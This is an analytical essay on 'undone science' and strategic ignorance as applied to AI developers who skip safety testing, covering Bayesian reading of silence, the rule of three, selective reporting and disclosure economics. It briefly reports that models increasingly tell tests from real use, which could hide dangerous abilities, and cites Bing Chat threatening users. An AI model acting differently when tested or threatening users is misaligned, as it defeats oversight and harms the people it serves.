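# Undone science and the choice by AI developers not to collect safety data

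## Undone science, agnotology and strategic ignorance

Undone science is research that an identifiable group needs or has asked for but that is left unfunded, unfinished or ignored. Sociologists of science developed the idea mainly in work on pollution and disease, where residents and patients wanted studies that industry and government had not done. The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence because the companies that build AI systems also hold most of the material needed to find out whether those systems do harm.

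Suppose a company runs a chatbot that several million people use every day. Doctors and parents ask whether long conversations with it leave some users more depressed. The company truthfully answers that it has no evidence of harm, but it has never surveyed its users or searched their conversations for signs of distress. It could give the same answer whether the chatbot was harmless or hurt one user in a hundred.

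A developer here is a company that trains and releases AI models or runs chatbots built on them. Pre-release evaluations are tests of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards before release. A system card is the document in which the developer reports a model's safety tests at release. Deployment data are records of what the model does in actual use, such as conversation logs, complaints and incident reports. Answering the question about depression mostly requires deployment data. Before release, a tester can send the model a scripted message from a distressed person and read the reply, but that reply is little evidence of what happens over three months of nightly conversation.

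The company in the example never produced the safety evidence, so it has none to hide. This is non-collection, which includes not running a test, not recording a failure and not studying a harm. It differs from suppression, in which a firm produces the evidence and then stops, alters or withholds it.

### Research that somebody asked for

*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010), the standard account of undone science, brings together four studies. Three concern research that at least some activists wanted and mostly did not get, on industrial chemicals, air pollution and the causes of cancer. The fourth concerns research that scientists themselves avoided because it seemed taboo or too contentious. David Hess, one of the co-authors, had been writing about the problem since 2007, with a focus on missing knowledge that a movement could have used against an industrial or political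 elite. He argues that because research is expensive and elites set the agendas of public and private funders, the questions that get answered tend to be the ones that elites find interesting or harmless. This can happen without a conspiracy. It is only a tendency, because elites disagree with one another, funders vary, and some projects are cheap enough to do without a grant.

Because some group has had to ask for the research, the missing knowledge is normally a known unknown, meaning that people can state the question and see that it has no answer. *Why Science Does Not Know*, Wehling's 2021 history of the study of scientific ignorance, gives a contrasting example in the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists did some risk assessment before mass production began in the 1930s, but the danger was an unknown unknown because nobody considered that the gases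 might rise to the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. It is much more reasonable to blame a company for skipping a test that doctors had specifically requested than to blame a manufacturer in 1935 for skipping one that no one had imagined.

Frickel and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociologist Matthias Gross between non-knowledge, which people consider worth pursuing, and negative knowledge, which they consider dangerous or not worth the trouble. A firm or industry may sincerely regard a gap as negative knowledge even when a movement regards the same gap as non-knowledge.

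One of the four studies shows how a firm can collect a lot of data without collecting the data people asked for. Residents near refineries and chemical plants in California and Louisiana suspected that bursts of toxic emissions were making them ill. To get a general picture of air quality, regulators took a twenty-four-hour sample every sixth day, and Louisiana's legal limits were averages over eight hours or a year. Activists used a cheap sampling device, the "bucket", to catch a few minutes of air while a plant was flaring or after an accident. In 2001 they reported benzene near one Louisiana refinery at 29 times the legal limit. State officials reasonably objected to such comparisons, because a sample lasting minutes cannot show that an eight-hour average is too high. But the averages could not answer the residents' question about peaks. In 2002, after residents of Norco had found high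 concentrations with their buckets, Shell Chemical began an extensive monitoring programme in the town. Frickel and colleagues note that it too measured long-term averages.

The residents could at least take their own samples. Researchers outside a chatbot company can ask volunteers for their conversations, but only the company has the full logs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) states more generally that the developers of the most advanced models have the most complete information about those models' risks. If the developer does not do the study, others may be unable to do it properly.

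### Agnotology and strategic ignorance

Agnotology is the study of how ignorance is produced and maintained. The historian Robert Proctor set out its programme in the opening chapter of Proctor and Schiebinger's collection *Agnotology* (2008), where he distinguished three kinds of ignorance.

- Some things are simply not yet known. This is the ordinary ignorance with which every inquiry starts, and scientists rather like it, because it gives them something to do.
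- Other knowledge gets lost through selection. European trading powers brought quinine home from their colonies but left behind the peacock flower, which women there used to end pregnancies. Governments wanted growing populations and had no use for it. Proctor thinks it quite possible that nobody ever decided to ignore the plant.
- And some ignorance people make or maintain on purpose, through secrecy or by spreading doubt. Proctor's main case is the tobacco industry.

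The chatbot company could fit any of these three categories, which look alike from outside. Proctor admits that the line between deliberate and inadvertent neglect is often unclear. He also observes that once suppression or apathy has made something unknown, it can stay unknown without further effort. For example, a test that a busy team dropped from its schedule can still be missing five years later without anybody having lied.

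Agnotology has a weakness as a guide to non-collection because, as Wehling points out, most work under that name deals with powerful companies casting doubt on sound findings that already exist. When nobody has done the study, there is no finding to attack, and a firm does not need to sponsor doubt because the question is already open. Undone science is the better concept for that situation, though Proctor's idea of "distraction science" still applies. In a conversation with the historian Peter Galison, Proctor uses the term for research that an industry funds to disguise a harm. A long list of publications therefore does not show that a firm has studied the harm people are worried about.

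*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives draw AI developers towards theoretical risks and away from the harms of systems already in use. Some of its evidence comes from lawsuits, in which the harms are alleged. Even if such a mismatch exists, it does not show that developers planned to distract attention from those harms.

The third idea, strategic ignorance, means not knowing something because not knowing is useful. The sociologist Linsey McGoey, who brought the phrase into sociology in 2007, told the magazine New Humanist that she defines it as "the ability to exploit the unknowns in any environment" to gain or keep power. Psychologists use the phrase for a person's avoidance of uncomfortable facts, but McGoey's definition also covers organisations and cases in which nobody feels uncomfortable.

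*The logic of strategic ignorance* (McGoey, 2012) examines McGoey's best-known case, the American licensing of Ketek, a Sanofi-Aventis antibiotic linked to liver failure. She found that doctors, regulators and the manufacturer often competed to show that they had known the least, rather than the most, because a party that knew nothing can deny liability after a disaster. Ignorance could therefore be as useful to a regulator as to a company.

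McGoey says that strategic ignorance is hard to detect and prosecute because its users either erase the evidence that could indict them or keep it from emerging. The most successful cases, she adds, are the ones nobody can detect. She is probably right, but this is an awkward prediction for a theory, because perfect avoidance and perfect innocence both leave no trace. An investigator cannot tell them apart from an absence of evidence alone and needs something else, such as a budget request that a manager refused or a test that the firm ran for one product and dropped for the next.

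### Four points at which evidence can go missing

The chatbot company may never have collected the missing evidence. Or it may have collected the raw data but not analysed it, analysed it but not shared the result, or shared the result in a misleading form.

Ezell and Bucknall (2025), in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, have a similar scheme, which they built from the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals. They sort by what the firm does. Under *information generation* they put influence over what research takes place and how. *Information visibility* is control over who sees the results, inside the firm as well as outside it. *Perceived information credibility* concerns how far people trust a piece of risk evidence and how they interpret it, and *information acknowledgment* covers avoiding or limiting the recognition of a risk. (They also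 list seven kinds of policy that might help, from stronger whistleblower protection to compulsory experiments.) The two schemes fit together roughly like this:

| Where the evidence stops | In the chatbot example | Closest practice in Ezell and Bucknall |
|---|---|---|
| Never collected | The company runs no survey and keeps no count of complaints | Generation |
| Collected, not analysed | It stores the conversations, and nobody searches them for distress | Generation; visibility, if safety staff cannot get at the logs |
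| Analysed, not shared | An analyst finds more distress among heavy users, and the memo stays inside | Visibility |
| Shared in a misleading form | The company publishes a figure that makes the problem look small | Perceived credibility |

Acknowledgment has no row of its own because a failure to acknowledge a problem can occur at any point. A team may notice a pattern and never record it as a risk, or a company may publish a figure and decline to call it a problem. Credibility also applies outside its row, since a firm can attack an outsider's study without sharing anything of its own.

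A company can do what the last row describes without reporting false numbers. Suppose a million people each send the chatbot 100 messages in a week, and 5,000 of them go through a crisis and send ten of those messages about suicide. The company can report that 0.05% of messages concern suicide or that 0.5% of users raised it. Both figures are correct, but the first makes the problem sound ten times smaller, and a parent would want to know the second.

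The first two rows are non-collection and the last two are suppression. The difference matters because a memo can leak or a court can order a company to hand it over, and stored conversations can be analyzed for as long as the company keeps them, but a survey that nobody ran leaves no data to find. Outsiders usually cannot tell which row a case belongs to. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observes that companies often share only limited information about their systems, especially before wide release. A system card with no result on emotional dependence could mean that the developer skipped the test, or that it ran the test and left out a result it disliked.

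Ezell and Bucknall write that AI firms often control how risk information is produced and shared, and that they *may* have incentives to preclude, conceal or distort it. Their scheme lists practices to check for, drawn from other industries. It does not establish that any given developer has engaged in them.

### Algorithmic agnotology

Alondra Nelson, a scholar of science and technology and former acting head of the White House science office, has gone further and argued that AI companies already practise a refined version of the older industrial tactics. She calls it "algorithmic agnotology". The announcement of the Tech Policy Lab's *Distinguished Lecture with Alondra Nelson* (2025) lists its methods as technical obscurantism, selective transparency and presenting AI's limitations as mysterious. Selective transparency means withholding information a firm already has, so the 2025 version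 mostly concerns the third and fourth rows of the table.

A year later, Nelson's emphasis had shifted. In the abstract for Harvard University's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026), she separates epistemic uncertainty, which more research could reduce, from stochastic uncertainty, which is due to chance and can't be removed by research. She argues that AI companies blur the two. This bears much more directly on the choice not to collect data, because a firm that persuades people something is unknowable has also explained why it never looked. For example, nobody can say whether a particular user will have a crisis next Tuesday, but it is possible to count how many users in a million have one in a given month.

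Nelson bases the argument on company statements, media coverage and scholarly literature, which are good sources for how firms talk about uncertainty but poor ones for which tests they decided not to run. Some of the mystery is also real. The *International AI Safety Report* lists developers' limited understanding of how their models operate among the technical obstacles to managing risk. A developer that says it cannot explain why a model gave a certain answer may be telling the truth, but it could still count how often the model gives that answer.

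### Which gaps count

The main objection to this approach is that nearly every possible study is undone. Proctor himself acknowledges that nobody can study everything, so almost everything gets left out. For example, no developer has checked how its chatbot affects users' handwriting. A critic could easily list a hundred such omissions, but the list would not be evidence against the company.

A gap in knowledge counts as undone science only if somebody asked for the knowledge, or plainly needed it to make a decision, and a feasible study could have provided it.

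Requiring a stated need rules out the handwriting, but it is a fairly weak filter because groups disagree about what they need. In the British breast cancer charity that Sahra Gibbon studied for the 2010 paper, few of the women wanted any say over research priorities, while a marginal part of the wider movement thought the environmental causes of the disease were badly neglected. Movements can also prevent studies. Joanna Kempner interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities for the same paper. One would not work with primates for fear of animal rights activists, and some alcohol researchers felt unable to run trials of moderate drinking. With chatbots, a doctor may request data on mental illness, while other people may object to a company searching private conversations for signs of it. Proctor counts the right to privacy as a form of ignorance that liberal states rightly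 protect, and a developer that cites it is not necessarily making an excuse.

Feasibility is the stricter of the two tests, and it is stricter than the sociologists themselves require. Wehling reports that Hess accepts that undone science may not be doable, at least in time to affect a political decision. Frickel and colleagues call the extreme case "undoable science", a term they take from a dispute over chlorine chemistry around the Great Lakes. Officials and industry wanted to judge chlorinated chemicals one at a time. There were tens of thousands of them, perhaps hundreds of thousands, and critics argued that no government could ever work through the list, so each call for more research on a single substance helped to sustain a system that could not succeed. This is a reasonable criticism of a regulatory system, but it would be unreasonable to blame one firm for not doing the impossible.

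Whether an AI company can reasonably claim ignorance depends largely on how the question is worded. Finding out whether a chatbot raises a country's suicide rate would take years of follow-up and a comparison group, so a company could fairly say that it does not know. But the company could estimate how many conversations last week included a user describing a plan for suicide, and what the chatbot replied, by searching logs it already keeps and paying trained people to read a sample with names removed. If doctors have asked for that second figure, its absence matters even before anyone knows why the company never produced it.

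## Weighing a claim that there is no evidence of harm

Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, although people often answer a company's claim of "no evidence of harm" by saying that it is not. A parent who looks into a child's bedroom and sees an empty bed has very good evidence that the child is not in bed, while a parent who has not opened the door has none. A chatbot company that reports nothing bad could be in either position, or somewhere in between, depending on how likely a real harm was to come to light.

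### What silence is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after learning something new, makes this exact. Let H be the claim that the chatbot does a particular harm, and let S be the fact that the company has reported no sign of it. Then

P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) / [P(S | H) × P(H) + P(S | not H) × P(not H)]

An informed outsider gives the harm a probability of P(H) beforehand and P(H | S) after the silence. The silence lowers that probability only if P(S | H), the chance of silence if the harm is real, is less than P(S | not H), the chance of silence if it isn't.

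Suppose the outsider starts with a 30% estimate that the chatbot is harmful. A test exists that raises an alarm for 80% of harmful chatbots and 5% of harmless ones. If the company certainly ran this test and would have reported an alarm, the chance of hearing nothing is 20% for a harmful chatbot and 95% for a harmless one. The formula gives 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.665), so the company's silence should lower the outsider's estimate from 30% to about 8%.

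If there was only a 25% chance that the company ran the test, its silence lowers the probability of harm only from 30% to about 26%. With a harmful chatbot, the outsider would hear nothing whenever the company skipped the test and in a fifth of the cases where it ran the test, which makes 80% in total. With a harmless chatbot, the figure is 98.75%. If the company never reports bad results and doesn't announce good ones either, silence is certain whether or not the chatbot is harmful, so the outsider's estimate should stay at 30%.

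These calculations assume that the company was equally likely to run the test whether or not the harm was real. If it is less willing to test for harms it suspects, its silence is even weaker evidence of safety.

They also assume that the test works. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in use. In one experiment they cite, language models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as more reliable models on standard benchmarks. A developer that ran only those benchmarks could truthfully report that it had tested for harm and found none. But if a test raises an alarm 5% of the time for harmful and harmless products alike, a clean result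 leaves the outsider at 30%, the same as if nobody had run it. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected.

A developer can measure how well its test works by running it on a model it knows has the problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) says that laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none publish how often their tests detect the problem.

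### "I would have heard about it by now"

Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, cite a 2009 paper by the philosopher of science Elliott Sober, who treats inference from missing evidence as a comparison of probabilities. On this view, failing to find a fossil midway between two species counts against their common ancestry if such a find was more likely with a common ancestor than without one. It may count for very little, since fossils are rare anyway. Sober also discusses an old example in which a fishing net has holes ten inches wide, so a catch with no small fish is no evidence about whether the lake has any. Air samples averaged over a whole day were no better evidence about the short bursts of benzene that the residents wanted to know about.

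Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that scientists who study the deep past appeal to missing evidence even when they did not strongly expect to find any. Brewer thinks they are right to, because the appeal leads them to related hypotheses that they can investigate. A developer's silence should likewise prompt people to find out whether anybody looked for harm, and with what instrument.

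Most people who conclude that a product is safe have no test in mind. They rely on the thought that Sanford Goldberg took as the title of an essay, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Goldberg holds that this thought can give knowledge under five conditions, which Pedersen and Kallestrup list. A source must cover the subject, and it must reliably find and pass on news of this kind. Enough time must have passed. The person must be in a position to receive such news, and must have heard none.

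The conditions hold for some chatbot harms and fail for others. If a popular chatbot began telling thousands of people to drink bleach, reporters and poison centres would notice within days, and someone who had heard nothing could fairly conclude that it hadn't happened. If the chatbot made one heavy user in a hundred more depressed over several months, no outsider could notice, because each case would look like ordinary depression and only the company has the records that might reveal a pattern. The source that Goldberg requires is then the company, and the dispute is about whether it looked.

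In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy (2026) defends a version of Goldberg's principle for trust in scientists but accepts a similar limit. Laypeople can expect to hear if the broad outlines of climate science change, but not if an estimate of warming is slightly revised. Levy also concedes that people can be wrong to think they would hear of such a change, without being able to tell that they are wrong. They may trust the absence of reports just as confidently when nobody is watching as when good researchers are.

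### The rule of three

Even a test that a company ran and reported honestly can miss a rare harm. If an event happens with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on p, which is the largest value still reasonably compatible with a clean result. This bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

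James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied it to surgeons' reports of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. In well-known series where no patient had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel, the results were compatible with a true rate of up to 4 in 1,000 or up to 12 in 100, depending on the series. They called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on one such study.

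If a harm occurs on average once in every 1,000 chatbot conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of missing it. In three million conversations a day, the harm would occur about 3,000 times.

Kaur applies this arithmetic to real safety tests, in which evaluators send a model a fixed set of harmful requests and count the bad replies. AdvBench, a widely cited set, has 520 requests, and the largest set Kaur examined has 2,100. The table shows the chance that a model with a given true rate of harm gives no bad replies during a test.

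| True rate of harm | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

Kaur concludes that existing tests give good evidence about common failures but are nearly useless for rare ones, and both conclusions seem right. A model that fails one time in a hundred will almost always fail at least once in the 520 requests of AdvBench. After a clean run, a developer can say that the failure rate on requests of this kind is probably below 0.57%, or about one in 174. This is useful to know, but it is a much weaker claim than "we observed no harmful outputs" suggests.

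In practice this upper bound on the failure rate is usually too low, because the trials are seldom independent. Test writers tend to produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. If each template has 25 variations and the results within a template have a correlation of only 0.1, 520 requests carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. The number of times the tester repeats each request also matters, because a model can respond differently to the same request. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates were near zero after a few attempts per request and settled at a higher level only after a moderate number of repeats.

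More fundamentally, the rule applies only to the kind of trial that the testers ran. Kaur compared two of the standard test sets with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users and found that the test requests resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the tests represent deliberate attacks. Zero failures on scripted requests set no upper bound on failures in three months of nightly conversation unless there is some reason to think the two are related.

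The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the true rate. Eypasch and colleagues call it the worst case compatible with the data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds out of caution can backfire in later decisions, and recommends using everything already known about the risk. A company with years of good records on a very similar product is entitled to count them as evidence.

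### Accurate tests that mislead together

In the examples so far, each company ran one test and either reported it or did not. Real developers run many tests, so they can choose which ones to report. Suppose a harmful chatbot goes through ten separate tests, each with an 80% chance of catching the harm. On average, it will pass two. The company can publish those two, with accurate numbers and a fair account of the method, and leave out the other eight.

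An outsider who again starts from a 30% probability of harm, and believes that the company ran only two tests, will lower that probability to about 2%. If the same outsider saw all ten results, they would be practically certain that the chatbot was harmful. Every published sentence was true, but the number of tests was left out. Nobody can interpret the two passes without that number, and checking the published tests for errors won't reveal it.

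Something similar happens with tests of ability, where the motive is plainer because high scores sell products. *GardenBench* (2026) reports that model providers often publish their own evaluations selectively. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites Meta's Llama 4 models, released in 2025. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. Readers would naturally assume that all the scores came from one model. LeCun's remark concerns ability, so it doesn't show that Meta or anyone else treats safety results this way, but if a developer did, readers would be misled for the same reason.

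### When silence counts against the company

It is tempting to go to the other extreme and treat silence as a confession. Bayes' rule allows this only where a harmful product was *more* likely to produce silence than a harmless one, and that depends on the company's reporting habits. Starting from 30% and using the same test as before, the outsider's probability of harm after silence would be:

| What the company does with results | It certainly ran the test | 25% chance that it ran the test |
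|---|---|---|
| Reports alarms and doesn't announce clean results | 8% | 26% |
| Reports nothing | 30% | 30% |
| Announces clean results and hides alarms | 87% | 35% |

The 87% is a serious reason for suspicion, but it depends on knowing that the company ran this test and would have announced good news. If there was only a one-in-four chance that it ran the test, its silence raises the probability by just five points, even if it always has the same habit of announcing good news. People who conclude that a company must be hiding something because it published nothing have usually assumed both facts without checking them.

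A gap in a developer's report can also have an innocent cause, and does not necessarily mean that the developer got a bad result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and found that the reports varied a great deal in what they included. Developers may have left out some details because they did not think them important or because of practical constraints. They may also have withheld sample questions for fear of revealing something dangerous.

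Researchers can sometimes check whether missing data go with bad results. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) did so for 1,122 cases in which scientists had tried replacing an existing method with AI. Many papers gave no figures for computing costs. Papers in which AI performed better were no more likely to give them than papers in which it did not (p = 0.814), so the check found no sign that researchers left costs out when AI compared badly. This check was possible because the performance results were published. A similar check on safety tests would require access to the company's files, because the test results themselves are unpublished.

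Missing evidence can affect a court's decision for reasons that have little to do with probability. *On the Absence of Evidence* (Tuzet, 2015) distinguishes two conclusions that lawyers draw from it. One is about what is plausibly true, and the other is a presumption, a rule about what the court should take as true when evidence is lacking. A legislature could decide that a developer with no test results must be treated as if its product were unsafe. There might be good reasons for such a rule, but it would not show whether the product was unsafe.

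Suspicion also has to be open to correction. If a company's silence is a reason to think harm is more likely, then a published result showing no harm has to be a reason to think it less likely, at least slightly. Someone who treats silence as a sign of guilt and dismisses every good result as an attempt to hide harm is no longer judging the company by evidence.

### Who should have to produce the evidence

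Governments face the same problem when they decide whether to regulate AI. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend a particular policy.

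Put this way, the dilemma can obscure the fact that the length of the wait for evidence depends partly on the companies that regulation would affect. Developers already hold much of that evidence and have not disclosed it.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the existing evidence is biased because companies disclose selectively, some harms are much harder to measure than others, and industry pays for much of the research. For example, after Microsoft released its Bing Chat assistant in 2023, users found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. If regulators refuse to act until the evidence is strong, whoever controls the evidence can delay regulation by producing little of it. The paper concludes that postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence is self-defeating,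 since those rules would produce the evidence.

A good safety record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986. By the exact version of the rule of three, nine flights without an accident are, on their own, compatible with a risk of up to 28% per flight.

People who want evidence of harm before AI is regulated have a serious case. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of advanced AI models, and said that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a technology investor, wants regulators to establish first what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. The arithmetic supports some of this caution for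 speculative harms. If a harm has a prior probability of 1% and the test described earlier raises an alarm, the probability of harm is still only about 14%, so a regulator that banned products on one such alarm would be wrong about six times in seven. A ban also has drawbacks, and without data nobody can tell whether it targets the right thing.

Casper and colleagues accept part of this argument. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by requiring risk assessments and incident reports. They say thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. This seems to me the right distinction, though they discuss the burdens of process rules only briefly.

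Registering a model takes only paperwork, but an independent risk assessment takes skilled staff and money, and a badly designed one could produce a lot of documentation but no knowledge. Recent calls for evidence have also been compared to similar-sounding statements from the tobacco and climate disputes. The similarity is a reason for care, but a demand for evidence can be a stalling tactic in one dispute and sound in another.

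The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. In an article that Casper and colleagues criticise, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy, but they also call for incident reporting and monitoring.

A high standard can apply to assurances of safety as well. Kaur calculates how much evidence would satisfy a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, this regulator needs evidence that shifts the odds towards safety a hundredfold. If an unsafe model would fail once in 100 trials and a safe one half as often, 915 trials without a failure are enough. If the unsafe model would fail once in 1,000 trials, the number is 9,204, and for once in 10,000 it is 92,097. Few developers could write that many realistic tests by hand, but a chatbot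 with three million conversations a day has that many in under an hour.

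## Working out when a firm gains by not testing

How much an outsider can infer from a company's silence depends on the company's habits of testing and publishing, which the company chooses. Since the early 1980s, economists have built simple models in which a firm decides whether to test a product and whether to publish the result. In the earliest models, firms revealed everything they knew.

### Unravelling, and where it stops

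Suppose five companies sell chatbots that differ only in safety. Buyers who knew how safe each one was would pay 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 for them. If no company publishes its safety results, buyers will pay only the average, 80, for any of them, so the two safest companies gain by publishing. The other three chatbots are worth 80, 70 and 60, so buyers will now pay only 70 for each, and the third company publishes too. The average for the last two is 65, so the better one also gains by publishing. Only the worst company stays silent, and buyers can infer that its chatbot is worth 60.

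Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in a paper of the same year, described it. If it always worked, governments would not need to force firms to disclose anything. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, lists eight assumptions behind it, including that disclosure costs nothing and that buyers have sensible expectations about firms that stay silent. The most important assumption for non-collection is that every firm already knows how good its own product is.

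In 1985 Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, worked out what happens without that assumption. In a market of 100 companies, for example, half might have safe chatbots worth 100 and half risky ones worth 60. Suppose 50 of the companies, chosen at random, have tested their chatbots. The 25 with good results publish them. The other 75 companies say nothing, 25 because they are hiding a bad result and 50 because they never tested. Buyers can't tell these two groups apart, so they pay all 75 the average value of a silent company's chatbot, about 73. A company with a bad result therefore gets 73 if it stays silent and 60 if it publishes.

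Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, write that such firms "ride on the coattails" of those that do not know. Companies that did not test lose by this, because their chatbots sell for 73 but are worth 80 on average. They would like to prove that they never tested, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify that a firm lacks this knowledge. A government has a better chance of finding out whether a firm tested, since it can demand documents and testimony under oath.

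### When a duty to disclose reduces testing

A legal duty to publish every result deals with this problem for results that firms already have, but it can remove their incentive to test. Suppose a company thinks its chatbot is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and buyers pay 80 if it publishes nothing. If disclosure is voluntary, the company can test, publish a good result and charge 100, or stay silent about a bad one and still charge 80. That averages 90, a gain of 10 from testing. If the law makes it publish whatever it finds, it can charge 100 after a good result but only 60 after a bad one. The average is then 80, the same as without testing, so even a very cheap test isn't worth buying.

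Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite published an extreme version of this result in 1985. As Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues explain in *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020), the firm in that model tests and reveals everything when disclosure is voluntary, and doesn't test at all when disclosure is mandatory. In Polinsky and Shavell's richer model, where testing costs vary between firms and each firm sets its own price, mandatory disclosure reduces testing but doesn't end it, because a firm that learns how risky its product is can still choose a better price.

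The gains of 10 and zero both assume that buyers still pay 80 when a firm publishes nothing. That is reasonable under mandatory disclosure, because a law-abiding firm that publishes nothing has not tested. Under voluntary disclosure, sensible buyers would suspect a silent firm of hiding something and pay less. If they pay s, testing gains the firm (100 − s)/2, which is 13.5 when s is 73 and 20 when s is 60. The difference between voluntary and mandatory disclosure is therefore even larger when buyers pay silent firms less. As Polinsky and Shavell point out, a firm that hasn't tested then loses money by staying silent too.

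When a firm reports no test results, the price of its product falls by an amount that depends on how many firms test, which in turn depends on that price. If the cost of a test is spread evenly between 0 and 40 across firms, the price settles at about 77. Testing then gains a firm about 12 before the cost of the test, so the 29% of firms with the cheapest tests run them. If firms had to disclose their results, none would test.

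If buyers pay only 60 when the company reports no result, it gains nothing by hiding a bad one, and unravelling is complete. The company might have preferred to promise never to test and save the cost, but if buyers believed the promise and paid 80, it could gain 10 by testing in secret. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* attributes disclosure to buyers' scepticism, and *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) shows that this scepticism can also push a firm into testing when tests are cheap and nobody can see which firms run them.

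Real buyers are probably less sceptical than this. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin. Players with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and the other players did not lower their estimates enough when nothing was disclosed. If buyers take silence as a sign of safety and pay 95, testing gains the company only 2.5 under voluntary disclosure and loses it 15 under mandatory disclosure. According to *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small fraction of naively optimistic buyers weakens a firm's incentive to disclose.

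Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, so disclosure laws don't necessarily do more harm than good. Firms test more under voluntary disclosure, but they publish the good results and hide the bad ones. Under a duty to disclose, some firms may therefore avoid collecting data instead of hiding it, and it isn't obvious which is worse.

Fewer tests are not always a loss either. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) argued that firms have too much incentive to investigate when disclosure is voluntary. In the example, a good result lets the company charge 20 more for the same chatbot without making anyone safer. Safety tests are valuable largely because a developer can fix the problems they reveal. Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves this out, because the firm decides how carefully to make its product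 before it learns how harmful the product could be.

Unlike the firms in the simplest models, AI developers usually know something about their products before any formal test. If buyers realise this, a decision not to test looks suspicious even under mandatory disclosure, and the price of an untested product falls below 80. This effect, which Polinsky and Shavell mention in a footnote, gives firms some reason to test that the basic example lacks. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* concludes that when sellers start out better informed than buyers, mandatory disclosure no longer leads to the ideal amount of investigation.

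If a regulator could dictate exactly which tests firms ran, a duty to disclose would not discourage testing. In practice, regulators can specify tests only roughly. Polinsky and Shavell cite American rules that required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was toxic.

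### What liability adds

A firm may also prefer ignorance because it can pay more in court for harm from a defect it knew about than from one it didn't know about. Suppose a test costs 1, a chatbot has a 20% chance of having a defect, and a fix costs 40. An unfixed defect does 100 worth of harm to other people. The firm pays the full 100 if it knew about the defect, but only 15 on average if it didn't, perhaps because few victims can prove their case.

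Not testing costs the company 0.2 × 15 = 3 on average. If it tests, it pays 1 for the test. If the test finds the defect, the company also pays 40 to fix it, since that is cheaper than paying 100. Testing therefore costs 1 + 0.2 × 40 = 9 on average. The company saves 6 by not testing, although the expected harm to other people is 20.

More generally, let t be the cost of the test, p the chance of a defect, F the cost of the fix and L what the company pays for harm it did not know of. As long as the company would fix any defect it found, testing pays only if

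L > F + t/p

Here that means L must exceed 40 + 1/0.2 = 45. A company has to test five chatbots on average to find one defect, so testing adds 5 to the cost of each fix.

| Change to the example | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 | No |
| The test is free | 3 | 8 | No |
| Known, unfixed harm costs 1,000 | 3 | 9 | No |
| The fix costs 5 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
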